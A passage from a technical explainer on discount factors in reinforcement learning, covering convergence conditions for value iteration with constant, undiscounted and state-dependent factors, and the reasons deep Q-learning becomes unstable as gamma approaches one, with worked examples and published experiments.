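These counts are worst cases, and they measure error in the values, which matters less than error in the policy. After two sweeps from zero with a gamma of 0.9, the robot's estimated values are 3.62 for a high battery and 2.08 for a low one, far from the true 16.95 and 15.25. Yet the best actions under these estimates are already optimal. The robot's choice depends only on the difference between the two values, which is 1.54 after two sweeps and 1.69 in the end. From then on, each sweep shrinks the error in the difference to 0.18 of its previous size, but shrinks the error in the overall level only to about 0.9 of its previous size.

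The difference converges almost as fast at a gamma of 0.999, where the ratio is 0.20. Five sweeps are then enough to cut the error in the difference a thousandfold, while the same reduction for the level takes 6,905 sweeps.

Mustafin, Olshevsky and Paschalidis (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *On Value Iteration Convergence in Connected MDPs*. They measure the *span* of the error, which is the largest error in any state minus the smallest, because adding the same constant to every value doesn't change which action looks best. They assume that the optimal policy is unique and that, under it, the agent can get from any state to any other without being locked into a fixed cycle. Then, after some number N of sweeps, the span is at most γᴺτ times its original size, where τ is below one and depends on the task. For n states, N is at most n² − 2n + 2.

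The extra factor τ comes from mixing. A sweep replaces the error in each state with roughly γ times a weighted average of the errors in the states that follow, and repeated averaging evens the errors out. The conditions are needed because this averaging doesn't always happen. If two states each lead only to themselves, or if they alternate and so swap errors, the span shrinks by exactly γ per sweep.

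A later paper, *Revisiting Value Iteration* (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025), relaxes the connectivity condition to let the agent leave some states for good, provided it ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. In the paper's nine-state example, the span still shrank at a steady rate well below one when gamma was 0.999. *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* (2025) finds that, in well-connected tasks, the bound on the number of sweeps grows only logarithmically as gamma approaches one.

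However, the proven speed-up can be tiny. In the 2024 proof, τ is one minus a very small probability raised to the power N, so it may be very close to one in a task with many states. The 2025 paper describes its own bound as generally conservative. The results explain why value iteration often converges faster than gamma suggests, but they are little help in predicting how many sweeps a particular large task will need.

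### Sums with a factor of one

When gamma is one, the contraction argument proves only that a sweep never widens the largest gap, which isn't enough to guarantee convergence. The sum itself may not exist either. With a reward of 1 on every step, the running total grows without limit, and the Bellman equation, v = 1 + v, has no solution. A policy that earns 2 per step forever also has an infinite return, so we can't tell that it is better by comparing returns, but we can by comparing the average reward per step.

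An undiscounted sum can stay bounded and still not converge. With rewards of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. With any γ below one, the discounted sum of these rewards converges to 1/(1 + γ), which is about 0.503 when γ = 0.99.

With a gamma of one, the return is still finite if the task always stops after a fixed number of steps H, because its absolute value is at most H × Rmax. Working backward from the last step gives the exact values after H sweeps. For such tasks, *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* requires only that the discount factors be non-negative, so they could all exceed one.

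The best action may then depend on how much time is left. Suppose the robot's battery is low and its rewards are undiscounted. With one step left, searching is worth 1 and recharging 0. With two steps left, searching is worth 2.2 and recharging 2. With three steps left, searching is worth 3.52 and recharging 3.8, and recharging stays better for any longer horizon. The state therefore has to include the number of steps remaining, or the agent can't tell which action is best.

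### Tasks that are sure to end

A task can also end at a random time. A *stochastic shortest path problem* has a gamma of one and a terminal state that gives no further reward. *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming* (2016) defines a *proper* policy as one that reaches the terminal state with probability one from every state.

Suppose that, from any state, the task ends within m steps with probability at least p. Its chance of lasting longer than km steps is then at most (1 − p)ᵏ. Summing these chances bounds the expected length by m/p, so no value exceeds Rmax × m/p in magnitude. In White's three-state chain, under a policy that moves right with probability 0.75, the task ends within three steps from any state with probability at least 0.75³, or about 0.42. The bound on the expected length is therefore about 7.1 steps, and the true expected length from the first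 state is 5.04.

If every policy is proper, a modified form of the contraction property holds. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes the Bellman operator as an *m-stage contraction*, because m sweeps together reduce the largest error by a fixed ratio even if a single sweep does not. A single sweep is also a contraction if the errors are weighted suitably. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026) uses this standard result to study how fast learning algorithms converge.

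One suitable weight, w(s), is the longest expected time to termination from state s under any policy. Each step uses one unit of that time, so the average of w over the next states is at most w(s) − 1. If the error in each state is at most d × w(s), then after a sweep it is at most d × (w(s) − 1). Each sweep therefore multiplies the weighted error by at most 1 − 1/w_max, where w_max is the largest weight. For the policy in White's chain, this factor is 1 − 1/5.04, or 0.80. A constant gamma of 0.80 has an effective horizon of five steps, so the expected length of the task plays the same role as the effective horizon.

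Many tasks also have improper policies. For example, an agent that always moves left in White's chain never finishes, so its return is minus infinity. This is harmless because a learner that compares values has no reason to choose that policy. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that value iteration converges if at least one policy is proper and every improper policy has a return of minus infinity from some state. This result holds even if the operator is not a contraction.

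Without discounting, the Bellman equation can have many solutions when an agent can loop forever at zero reward. Suppose an agent in a single state can stay for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of −1. The Bellman equation is v = max(v, −1), and every number from −1 upwards solves it. Value iteration goes to −1 if it starts at −5, but never moves if it starts at −0.4 or 0. The best return is 0, from staying forever, while the best return for a policy that finishes is −1. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) studies this problem in tasks with non-negative costs. Within a suitable class, the smallest solution of Bellman's equation is the lowest cost over all policies, and the largest is the lowest cost over proper policies, which eventually terminate. Value iteration may approach either solution, depending on where it starts.

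A designer who sets gamma to one should therefore check that the agent can't postpone termination without being penalized. A small penalty per step is enough in this example. Any gamma below one also makes the solution unique, but that solution is 0, the value of the policy that never finishes.

### Discount factors that sometimes exceed one

Values are finite if every discount factor is at most some constant g below one, because the earlier contraction proof still holds with γ(s) in place of γ. *AdaGamma* (2026), a paper on learning state-dependent factors, shows for a fixed policy that the contraction ratio is then g and the values are at most Rmax/(1 − g). Such a bound is not necessary, however, since White's chain has a factor of one on every move except the last and still has finite values for any policy that is sure to finish.

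Some factors can even exceed one. Suppose a process alternates between state A, with a factor of 1.1, and state B, with a factor of 0.8, and gives a reward of 1 in each. The factor applies to the transition out of the state:

v(A) = 1 + 1.1 v(B)

v(B) = 1 + 0.8 v(A)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v(A) = 2.1 + 0.88 v(A), so v(A) = 17.5 and v(B) = 15. The sum is finite because every two steps multiply the weight of later rewards by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

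Value iteration still converges here, but a single sweep can increase the largest error. If the error is 1 in both states, one sweep changes it to 1.1 in A and 0.8 in B. A second sweep brings both errors to 0.88.

In *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, John Stachurski and Junnan Zhang turn this idea into a general condition, *eventual discounting*. Let β₀, β₁ and so on be the successive discount factors, and define

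rₙ = the largest value, over all starting states, of E[β₀ × β₁ × … × βₙ₋₁]

Eventual discounting holds if rₙ is below one for some n. In the alternating example, r₁ is 1.1 but r₂ is 0.88, so the condition holds at n = 2. With a constant factor, the condition is the usual one that gamma is below one.

The definition would be awkward to check one n at a time, but for a finite number of states a single calculation is enough. Build a matrix L whose entry for states i and j is

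L(i, j) = β(i) × (probability of moving from i to j)

Each row sum of Lⁿ is the expected product of the first n discount factors, starting from that row's state. The largest of these products changes by some ratio at each step, and the long-run geometric average of that ratio is the *spectral radius* of L. For a matrix with no negative entries, the spectral radius equals the largest eigenvalue. Stachurski and Zhang prove that eventual discounting holds exactly when the spectral radius is below one. In the alternating example, the spectral radius is the square root of 0.88, or about 0.938.

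Their main theorem recovers nearly everything that holds for a constant gamma. It assumes bounded rewards and some continuity conditions that any task with finitely many states and actions meets. Under these assumptions, every policy has a finite value, an optimal policy exists, and the Bellman equation has exactly one bounded continuous solution, which is the optimal value function. Value iteration converges to this function, as does policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy exactly and switching to the actions that look best under the resulting values. Unlike with a constant gamma, however, a sweep of value iteration is not guaranteed to reduce the largest error.

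The condition is also hard to weaken. Stachurski and Zhang show under mild assumptions that if all rewards lie between two positive numbers, the expected sum is infinite whenever the spectral radius is one or more. A weaker condition would have to restrict the rewards, for example by requiring that they cancel out or stop.

### Why persistence matters

The average discount factor doesn't determine whether the sum is finite. In the alternating example, the average is 0.95. If the process instead repeats its current state with some fixed probability, it still spends half its time in each state, so the average stays at 0.95, but the values change enormously.

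| Chance of repeating the current state | Spectral radius | Value at factor 1.1 | Value at factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict alternation) | 0.938 | 17.5 | 15 |
| 0.5 (independent draws) | 0.950 | 23 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 0.983 | 72.5 | 35 |
| 0.85 | 0.997 | 485 | 185 |
| 0.99 | 1.089 | infinite | infinite |

With independent draws, the expected product of n factors is the product of their averages, 0.95ⁿ, so only the mean matters. When states persist, high factors come in runs and compound. At a repeat probability of 0.99, a run in the 1.1 state has a 0.99 chance of lasting another step, and that step multiplies the weight of later rewards by 1.1. Since 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 is greater than 1, the weight of long runs grows faster than their probability falls. The expected sum becomes infinite when the repeat probability reaches 6/7, or about 0.857, where the average run lasts seven steps.

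In the last row, almost every individual path still has a finite sum. Over a long path, the two factors occur about equally often, so the weight is multiplied by about the square root of 0.88 per step on average. The expected value is infinite because very rare paths have enormous returns. If a learner estimated this value by averaging sampled returns, the average would look plausible for a while, but occasional huge jumps would keep it from ever settling.

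The Bellman equations can have a solution even when the discounted sum is infinite. At a repeat probability of 0.99, solving the two linear equations gives −11.8 for the first state and 4.4 for the second. The negative value is a sign of trouble because every reward is 1. Thomas Sargent and John Stachurski's textbook *Dynamic Programming* proves that, when all rewards are positive, the equations have a unique positive solution exactly when the spectral radius is below one. When rewards have mixed signs, a negative value no longer signals a problem, so it is safer to compute the spectral radius before trusting the solution.

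Whether the sum is finite is a practical question in economic models. In one that Stachurski and Zhang examine, the discount factor starts at 1.02 and stays there each period with probability at most 0.82, then falls permanently below one. The condition holds easily, since 0.82 × 1.02 is about 0.84. In the model mentioned earlier whose factor averages 0.99875, the spectral radius is 0.9996, so the condition still holds, but the effective horizon is about 2,500 periods rather than the 800 implied by the average factor. In another family of models, raising the persistence of the discount process from 0.92 to 0.94 increases the long-run ratio from 0.981 to 1.006, which makes the sum infinite.

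*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* also allows factors above one, but it requires the sum of the weights to stay below a fixed limit on every possible path. The model with the factor of 1.02 fails this condition because the high factor could last for any number of periods. The model still satisfies eventual discounting, which weights each path by its probability.

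### When the agent's actions affect the factor

Stachurski and Zhang assume that the discount process is *exogenous*, which means that the agent can't influence it. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover a robot that can choose to walk near a staircase. Sargent and Stachurski's book handles such cases, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, by giving each policy σ its own matrix:

L_σ(s, s′) = γ(s, σ(s), s′) × P(s′|s, σ(s))

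The book requires the spectral radius of L_σ to be below one for every policy σ. The values of a policy are then v_σ = (I − L_σ)⁻¹r_σ, where I is the identity matrix and r_σ lists the policy's immediate rewards. The optimality results carry over, and policy iteration finds an exactly optimal policy in finitely many steps. Under this condition, the classic convergence results therefore extend to factors above one for finite tasks, which Pitis had left as a question for future work.

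The requirement covers every policy, including ones that look too bad to matter. Suppose that in state A of the alternating example the agent may also stay put for a reward of −1, with the factor still 1.1. Staying forever has a return of minus infinity, but staying for one step and then moving on is worth −1 + 1.1 × 17.5 = 18.25, more than the 17.5 from moving on at once. Staying for two steps is worth 19.08, and each further step adds more. No best policy exists, because the agent can always improve on a finite stay by waiting one step longer, while staying forever is the worst choice. The matrix for staying put has a spectral radius of 1.1, so the book's condition correctly excludes this task.

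Checking every policy separately is impossible in a large task, since ten actions in each of a hundred states give 10¹⁰⁰ policies. *Dynamic Programming* instead uses a single matrix whose entry for each pair of states is the largest value, over all available actions, of the discount factor times the transition probability. If the spectral radius of this matrix is below one, the discounted sum is finite under every policy. The test can fail even when every policy's sum is finite, because the matrix may combine entries from different actions in a way that no single policy could.

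If a task ends and the discount factor is one until then, L_σ contains only the probabilities of moving between non-terminal states. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) shows that the spectral radius of L_σ is below one when the policy is proper. In White's chain, the spectral radius is about 0.69 for the policy that moves right with probability 0.75, so in the long run the probability that the task is still going falls by about 31 per cent per step.

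### Learning the values from experience

Q-learning learns from sampled transitions, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities that value iteration requires. *Transition Based Discount Factor for Model Free Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that tabular Q-learning converges when the discount factor depends on the transition and is always below one. It gives a similar proof for SARSA, a variant that learns the values of the policy it is following. Convergence requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Its learning rates must also fall slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that it can correct any initial error, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that the noise averages out.

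Under these conditions, the proof uses the same contraction as before, with the largest factor in the table as the ratio. The underlying theorem, by John Tsitsiklis, is more general because it allows a different weight for the error in each state. In the alternating example, with weights of 17.5 and 15, a single sweep multiplies the weighted error by at most 0.943, even though one of the factors is 1.1. Keeping every factor below one is therefore a convenient assumption for Q-learning, but stricter than the theorem requires.

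*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) gives an example in which Q-learning settles on wrong values and a wrong policy because some states have a discount factor of exactly one and loop back to themselves without reward. As a simpler example, suppose an agent can either wait, which returns it to the same state with no reward and a factor of one, or leave for a reward of 1. If its estimate for waiting is 5, after a lucky start or a poor initial guess, the learning target for waiting is 0 + 1 × 5 = 5, so further experience of waiting never corrects the estimate. With a factor of 0.99 on the loop, the target would be 4.95 and then gradually fall until leaving had the higher estimate.

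### Unbounded rewards

If rewards are unbounded, the bound Rmax/(1 − γ) does not apply, but the discounted sum may still be finite. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on have a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at a gamma of 0.9. If rewards grow by a constant ratio, the sum is finite only when gamma times that ratio is below one. At a gamma of 0.9, growth of 5 per cent per step gives a finite sum because 0.9 × 1.05 is 0.945, but growth of 12 per cent does not because 0.9 × 1.12 is 1.008.

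Stachurski and Zhang extend eventual discounting to such cases by including growth in the product. Suppose an investor's wealth can grow by at most 5 per cent per step and the discount factor is 0.97. If the reward is proportional to wealth, the product is 0.97 × 1.05 ≈ 1.02, which is above one, so the condition fails. If the reward is proportional to the square root of wealth, the product is 0.97 × √1.05 ≈ 0.994, and the values are finite. When growth and discounting both vary, the expected product of the two must fall below one over some number of steps. This condition is harder to satisfy when high growth coincides with high discount factors.

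Another approach measures errors relative to a function that grows with the state, so that a large error counts for less where the values are large. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (2023) combines this with state-dependent discounting. It tracks a separate error for each state of the outside process, as *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (2021) had done for bounded rewards. Each sweep multiplies this list of errors by at most a fixed matrix, and the errors shrink to zero with repeated sweeps if the matrix has a spectral radius below one. In the alternating example, this calculation took the errors from 1 and 1 to 1.1 and 0.8, and then to 0.88 and 0.88.

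## Why does deep reinforcement learning become unstable as gamma approaches one?

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), published in 2015, learned to play Atari games from screen images. Atari scores are undiscounted, but DQN trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. The agent chose an action every four frames, so at 60 frames per second this horizon covered less than seven seconds of play.

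DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table of Q-values. It stores past transitions and trains the network on random samples of them, a method called *experience replay*. It computes the next-state values in the learning targets with a *target network*, a copy of the main network that is updated only occasionally.

Ten years later, 0.99 was still the usual choice. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, treat it as the default both for a later variant of DQN and for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular actor-critic method. They also used a tuning program to search between 0.8 and 1 for PPO's best discount factor on their task, and it selected 0.986. No theorem yields these particular values. Practitioners often explain them by saying that training becomes unstable as gamma approaches one, an explanation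 that covers several mechanisms. Some of these can be derived in a few lines of algebra, while the evidence for others comes from experiments.

### How small errors add up

If every learning target is too high by a constant e, the learned value settles e/(1 − γ) above the correct one, just as it would if every reward were too high by e. If the errors vary but never exceed e in size, e/(1 − γ) still bounds the error of value iteration in the long run, because each sweep multiplies the old error by at most γ and adds at most e.

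The effect on the policy can be larger. Let δ be the largest error in the values. When the agent compares two actions, it may overrate one by γδ and underrate the other by γδ, so a single wrong choice can cost up to 2γδ. If it makes such a mistake on every step, the total loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). Substituting e/(1 − γ) for δ gives a bound of 2γe/(1 − γ)². For an e of 0.1:

| Gamma | Bound on the error in values | Bound on the policy's loss | Largest possible loss if rewards lie between 0 and 1 |
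|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1,980 | 100 |

Both bounds are theorems, but the last column shows that the second is very loose here. No policy can lose 1,980 when the best possible return is 100. The bound grows with the square of the horizon, while the possible loss grows only linearly.

An error that raises all the action values equally does no harm to the policy, but one that favours some actions over others can. Suppose an agent can leave a room for a reward of 5, which ends the task, or stay for a reward of 0. If each target for staying is too high by 0.1 and those for leaving are correct, staying forever appears to be worth 0.1/(1 − γ). That is 1 at a gamma of 0.9, so the agent leaves. At 0.99 it is 10, so the agent stays and never gets the 5. The same error of 0.1 changes the agent's choice once gamma exceeds 0.98.

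### Tetris with a lower factor

If errors grow faster with gamma than the benefit of looking ahead, an agent may do better with a guidance factor below the task's own discount factor. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer found such a case in Tetris. Their score was the number of completed lines removed, so the evaluation factor was one. They used approximate value iteration, which fits the values to a set of board features after each sweep. They trained ten times with each of several guidance factors and tested the policies on 100 games.

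The policies removed about 4,000 lines per game with a discount factor of one and a little over 20,000 with factors between 0.84 and 0.88, even though a factor of 0.86 has an effective horizon of only about seven pieces.

To explain this, Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into two parts. The *discount error* comes from solving a problem with a lower factor β when the true factor is γ. It is at most

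Rmax × (γ − β)/[(1 − β)(1 − γ)]

and falls to zero as β rises to γ. The *approximation error* comes from the imperfect fit, and its bound rises steeply with β. They assume that the error of each fit is at most a fraction ε of the largest possible value, Rmax/(1 − β). The policy-loss bound then becomes 2βεRmax/(1 − β)³, with a third power because the error of each fit now grows with the horizon too.

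In the paper's example, the true discount factor is 0.9, rewards are at most 10 and ε is 0.01. The two bounds sum to 180 if the algorithm uses 0.9 itself, but to about 69 if it uses a β of 0.77. In general, lowering the factor reduces the total bound whenever ε exceeds (1 − γ)²/[2(1 + 2γ)]. When the true factor is 0.99, an ε of 0.00002 is enough, so by this criterion almost every approximate method should use a lower factor.

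That conclusion would be too strong, as Petrik and Scherrer themselves argue, because the bounds are loose. In the same example, no policy can lose more than 100, so a bound of 180 gives no information about the policy. They also use a two-state task to show how loose a related bound can be. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the second state for a reward of 2, and it then receives 2 on every later step. Suppose the agent's current value estimates are those for always staying where it is. At a gamma of 0.999, the estimate for the first state is then too low by 1,000, but the standard bound allows an error of 1,000,000. The bound is calculated as if the mistake recurred on every step, whereas the agent would leave the first state at once and never return.

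Their other explanation is that Tetris rarely gives rewards, but fitting errors enter at every step. The board is ten squares wide and each piece fills four, so a player completes a line on average every 2.5 pieces. Lowering gamma should therefore remove more error than reward. In a small test on a chain of seven states, a lower gamma was more attractive with a single reward than with random rewards in every state.

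This argument is plausible, but its numerical prediction is weak. For a true factor of 0.99, the argument predicts a benefit from lowering the factor by at least 0.1 only if the approximation error is at least 0.4/(1 − γ), or 40. A game with one line every 2.5 pieces is worth only about 40 at that factor, so the error would have to be as large as the game's total value. The fivefold improvement is a solid measurement for this algorithm and these features, but the theory does not establish its cause. Petrik and Scherrer recommend using the theory only for a first guess and then finding the best factor by trial.

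### Why the maximum makes errors worse

Q-learning's errors also tend to be positive, because its target uses the highest estimate among the next actions, which is often one that happens to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth zero, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5, although neither estimate is biased.

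Bootstrapping carries this bias into later updates. If new errors of the same size arise at every update, the learned value satisfies Q = γ(Q + 0.5), which gives 4.5 when γ is 0.9 and 49.5 when γ is 0.99. The bias grows with the number of actions. In Atari games with 18 actions, at least one estimate is almost always too high, so the learned values approach 9 and 99.

The expected maximum of noisy estimates is at least the maximum of their expected values. How much harm this does in a neural network is less certain, because the errors are neither independent nor equal in size. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further effect, which arises because many Q-networks process every image through the same layers and have a separate output for the value of each action.

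Suppose an agent fires a shot and gets a reward of 1. Training raises the value of firing in that state. The next image looks almost the same, so the value of firing rises there too and soon becomes the highest of any action. The target for the first shot is now 1 plus gamma times this inflated value. If the two values rise together, they approach the solution of Q = 1 + γQ, which is the value of getting a reward of 1 on every step, even though the agent got only one reward. That value is 10 when gamma is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

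That idealised calculation assumes the agent replays one transition over and over. To look for the effect in practice, Chen and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game *Alien* and counted how often the best next action matched the action just taken. By chance, fewer than two of the 32 transitions in each training batch would match, but the actual counts were consistently higher. This fits their account but is not conclusive, because consecutive frames differ so little that repeating an action is often correct. The experiments vary other settings rather than gamma, so the effect's dependence on gamma comes from the formula.

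### Larger values and noisier returns

As gamma rises, values grow in proportion to the effective horizon, but the differences between actions often don't. The table illustrates this with the can-collecting robot, which should recharge when its battery is low. It compares following that policy with searching once more before returning to it.

| Gamma | Value of recharging | Value of one more search | Difference as a share of the value |
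|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.25 | 15.03 | 1.4% |
| 0.99 | 165.28 | 164.95 | 0.19% |
| 0.999 | 1,665.28 | 1,664.95 | 0.02% |

A network whose estimates are accurate to within half a per cent would choose the right action when gamma is 0.9 but might not when it is 0.99. Chen and colleagues point out that even unbiased noise leads to wrong actions when the values of the best two actions are close. These wrong actions also affect learning, because the agent collects its next data by taking them.

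Petrik and Scherrer give a reason to expect errors to grow with the values. For example, a function might have to assign the same value to two states, one with a reward of 1 on every step forever and the other with no reward. Their true values are 1/(1 − γ) and 0, so the best single estimate is halfway between them. Its error for each state is 5 when gamma is 0.9 and 50 when gamma is 0.99.

Returns also become noisier as gamma approaches one. If successive rewards are independent and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 5.3 at a gamma of 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. The variance is larger if rewards are positively correlated. For example, if one coin toss at the start decides whether every reward is +1 or −1, the variance is 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 at a gamma of 0.99.

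In the independent case, the standard deviation of the returns grows more slowly than the values because it is the square root of the variance, so the overall level of the values becomes easier to estimate in relative terms. But comparing two actions becomes harder. Suppose the robot's returns had the variances just given, and it estimated each action's value by averaging complete returns. To bring the standard error of the difference down to the size of the true gap, it would need about 220 returns per action at a gamma of 0.9, 970 at 0.99 and 9,100 at 0.999.

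Temporal-difference learning avoids most of this noise, but it accumulates errors in its estimates because it bootstraps. Raising gamma therefore makes learning harder with either method.

### Divergence with a single weight

The errors described so far are finite, but with function approximation, value estimates can also grow without limit, even when gamma is well below one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. A state s₁ leads to a state s₂, and the agent estimates their values as w and 2w, where w is its only weight. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero.

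Now suppose the agent updates only from transitions out of s₁. Its target is 0 + γ × 2w and its current estimate is w, so the TD error is (2γ − 1)w. With a learning rate η, the update is

w ← w + η(2γ − 1)w = w × [1 + η(2γ − 1)]

If gamma is above 0.5, the bracket is greater than one, so repeating the update makes w grow exponentially. The table starts from w = 1 and uses a learning rate of 0.1.

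| Gamma | Multiplier per update | w after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | about 2,200 |
| 0.99 | 1.098 | about 11,500 |
| 1 | 1.1 | about 13,800 |

The values of s₁ and s₂ share a weight, so raising the estimate for s₁ by 1 raises its target by 2γ. When gamma is above 0.5, the target rises by more than the estimate, and the gap between them grows. If the values were stored separately in a table, updating s₁ would leave s₂ unchanged, and the estimate would reach its target.

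This is why the contraction proof for value iteration, which concerns tables whose entries can change separately, does not carry over to neural networks. The example shows that a gamma below one does not guarantee stable deep Q-learning, even though it makes the Bellman operator a contraction. Choosing a lower gamma does not guarantee stability either. If the two estimates were w and 10w, the weight would diverge for any gamma above 0.1.

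A target network slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. Between copies, the target network holds the value of s₂ fixed at twice the old weight, so w moves towards 2γ times the old weight and stays close to it. At a gamma of 0.99, copying the network every 100 updates nearly doubles w each time, whereas 100 updates without a target network would multiply it by 11,500.

Changing the data solves the problem here. If s₂ leads back to itself with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the task, an agent that follows the process spends an average of ten steps in s₂ for each step in s₁. At a gamma of 0.99, an update from s₁ adds 0.98ηw to the weight, and an average update from s₂ subtracts 0.436ηw. With ten updates from s₂ for each one from s₁, the weight shrinks to zero. If both states are updated equally often, the weight grows unless gamma is below about 0.89. Lowering gamma can therefore restore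 stability in a particular case, but it doesn't guarantee stability in general.

Data is *on-policy* if it matches the policy under evaluation and *off-policy* otherwise. Divergence of this kind requires function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data together, a combination that Sutton and Barto call the *deadly triad*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DQN has all three, and that its data is off-policy because its replay memory contains actions from older policies. According to Murphy, this divergence occurs because bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise a fixed objective, so no single quantity has to improve with each update.

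Simple TD learning provably converges when the data is on-policy and the values are linear in the weights. A neural network is not linear in its weights, and *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example in which even on-policy learning diverges. But a more flexible function can also prevent divergence. When van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable parameter to the two-state example, the values at first grew as before but then returned to zero.

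*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) examines when an update to a deep Q-network behaves like a contraction. It approximates each update as linear to work out how changing one value affects the others. Achiam and colleagues used this analysis to build an algorithm that learned stably on simulated robot control tasks without a target network, which is a common safeguard. Its scores were near or above the best at the time, so a target network is not always necessary.

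### How often do deep Q-networks diverge?

The two-state example proves that divergence can happen, but it doesn't show how often. To find out, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They compared four learning rules, three bootstrapping lengths, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the replay memory. They ran each of the 336 combinations three times per game for about 20 million frames.

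All the runs used a gamma of 0.99 and limited each reward to between −1 and 1, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. Van Hasselt and colleagues use the term *soft divergence* for estimates that exceed this bound. It occurred often, and some estimates rose above a million. But none became infinite, and most large values later fell back below 100, much as they did in the two-parameter example.

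Plain Q-learning without a target network soft-diverged in 61 per cent of runs. *Double Q-learning* reduces overestimation by using one network to choose the next action and another to value it, so that a chance overestimate in one is less likely to enter the target. A variant that takes the value from the network being trained soft-diverged in 33 per cent of runs, while the standard form, which takes it from the target network, did so in only about 10 per cent. This suggests that both overestimation and bootstrapping from a changing network contribute to soft divergence.

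The other settings mattered too:

| Change | Learning rule | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | Q-learning | 94% | 21% |
| Sampling large errors much more often | Q-learning | 52% | 77% |
| Sampling large errors much more often | Double Q-learning | 2% | 23% |
| Larger network | Q-learning | 53% | 67% |

The first row fits the theory of accumulating errors. If the agent adds up ten actual rewards before it bootstraps, it multiplies the next estimate by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, instead of 0.99. A constant error e in each target then adds up to about 10e instead of 100e. The next two rows fit the deadly triad account, because sampling large errors more often makes the data more off-policy. The last row contradicts van Hasselt and colleagues' prediction that larger networks would behave more like lookup tables and diverge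 less.

Soft divergence tended to accompany lower scores, but not consistently. Some Q-learning agents played reasonably well even with value estimates of around 1,000, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly. Larger networks soft-diverged more often under Q-learning but also produced the best scores.

This study gives strong evidence about what causes unrealistic values at a gamma of 0.99, but it didn't vary gamma, so it can't show how quickly the problem grows as gamma approaches one.

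### An experiment that varied gamma

Nguyen and colleagues did vary gamma, in a much smaller task with a known near-optimal policy. The task is to control a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions through random changes and recombination. The algorithm searches for a hidden string of n bits and receives only the number of correct bits in each guess. At every step, an agent sees the current number of correct bits and chooses how many new candidates to generate. The aim is to find the string in as few guesses as possible, and all guesses count equally, so the evaluation factor is one.

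They trained a double DQN with two layers of 50 units, using five guidance factors and strings of 50 to 300 bits. They did ten training runs per setting, each lasting 500,000 steps, and saved the policy every 2,000 steps. A good policy needs about 67 steps for 50 bits and 150 steps for 100 bits. At a gamma of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is long enough for the 50-bit task but too short for the 100-bit task.

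They also tried three reward designs. The plain reward was the number of newly correct bits minus the number of guesses. The scaled version divided this by n. The shifted version subtracted a constant from every reward, which encourages exploration by making untried actions look better. The table gives the average number of guesses per bit for the best policies on 300 bits, where lower is better. A policy from mathematical theory needs 6.28, and the near-optimal one needs 5.75.

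| Gamma | Plain reward | Scaled reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.92 | 7.26 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 6.17 | 5.99 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.80 | 6.19 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.18 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.10 | 6.28 |

Training without discounting was best with the plain reward and, by a small margin over a gamma of 0.99, with the scaled reward. With the shifted reward, 0.99 was best and higher values did worse. A gamma of one therefore does not always make training a deep Q-network fail. In this task, a limit on guesses ends every training episode, even under a bad policy, so undiscounted returns are finite.

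These figures leave out much of the instability because they describe only the best policy from training. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how far the agent trailed the theoretical policy throughout training. With 100 bits and the plain reward, raising gamma from 0.99 to one reduced this gap from 4.32 to 0.99. With the shifted reward, the same change increased the gap from 0.34 to 4.26, although the best policy became only about 3 per cent worse. The agent could still find good policies with the shifted reward and no discounting, but most of its policies during training were poor.

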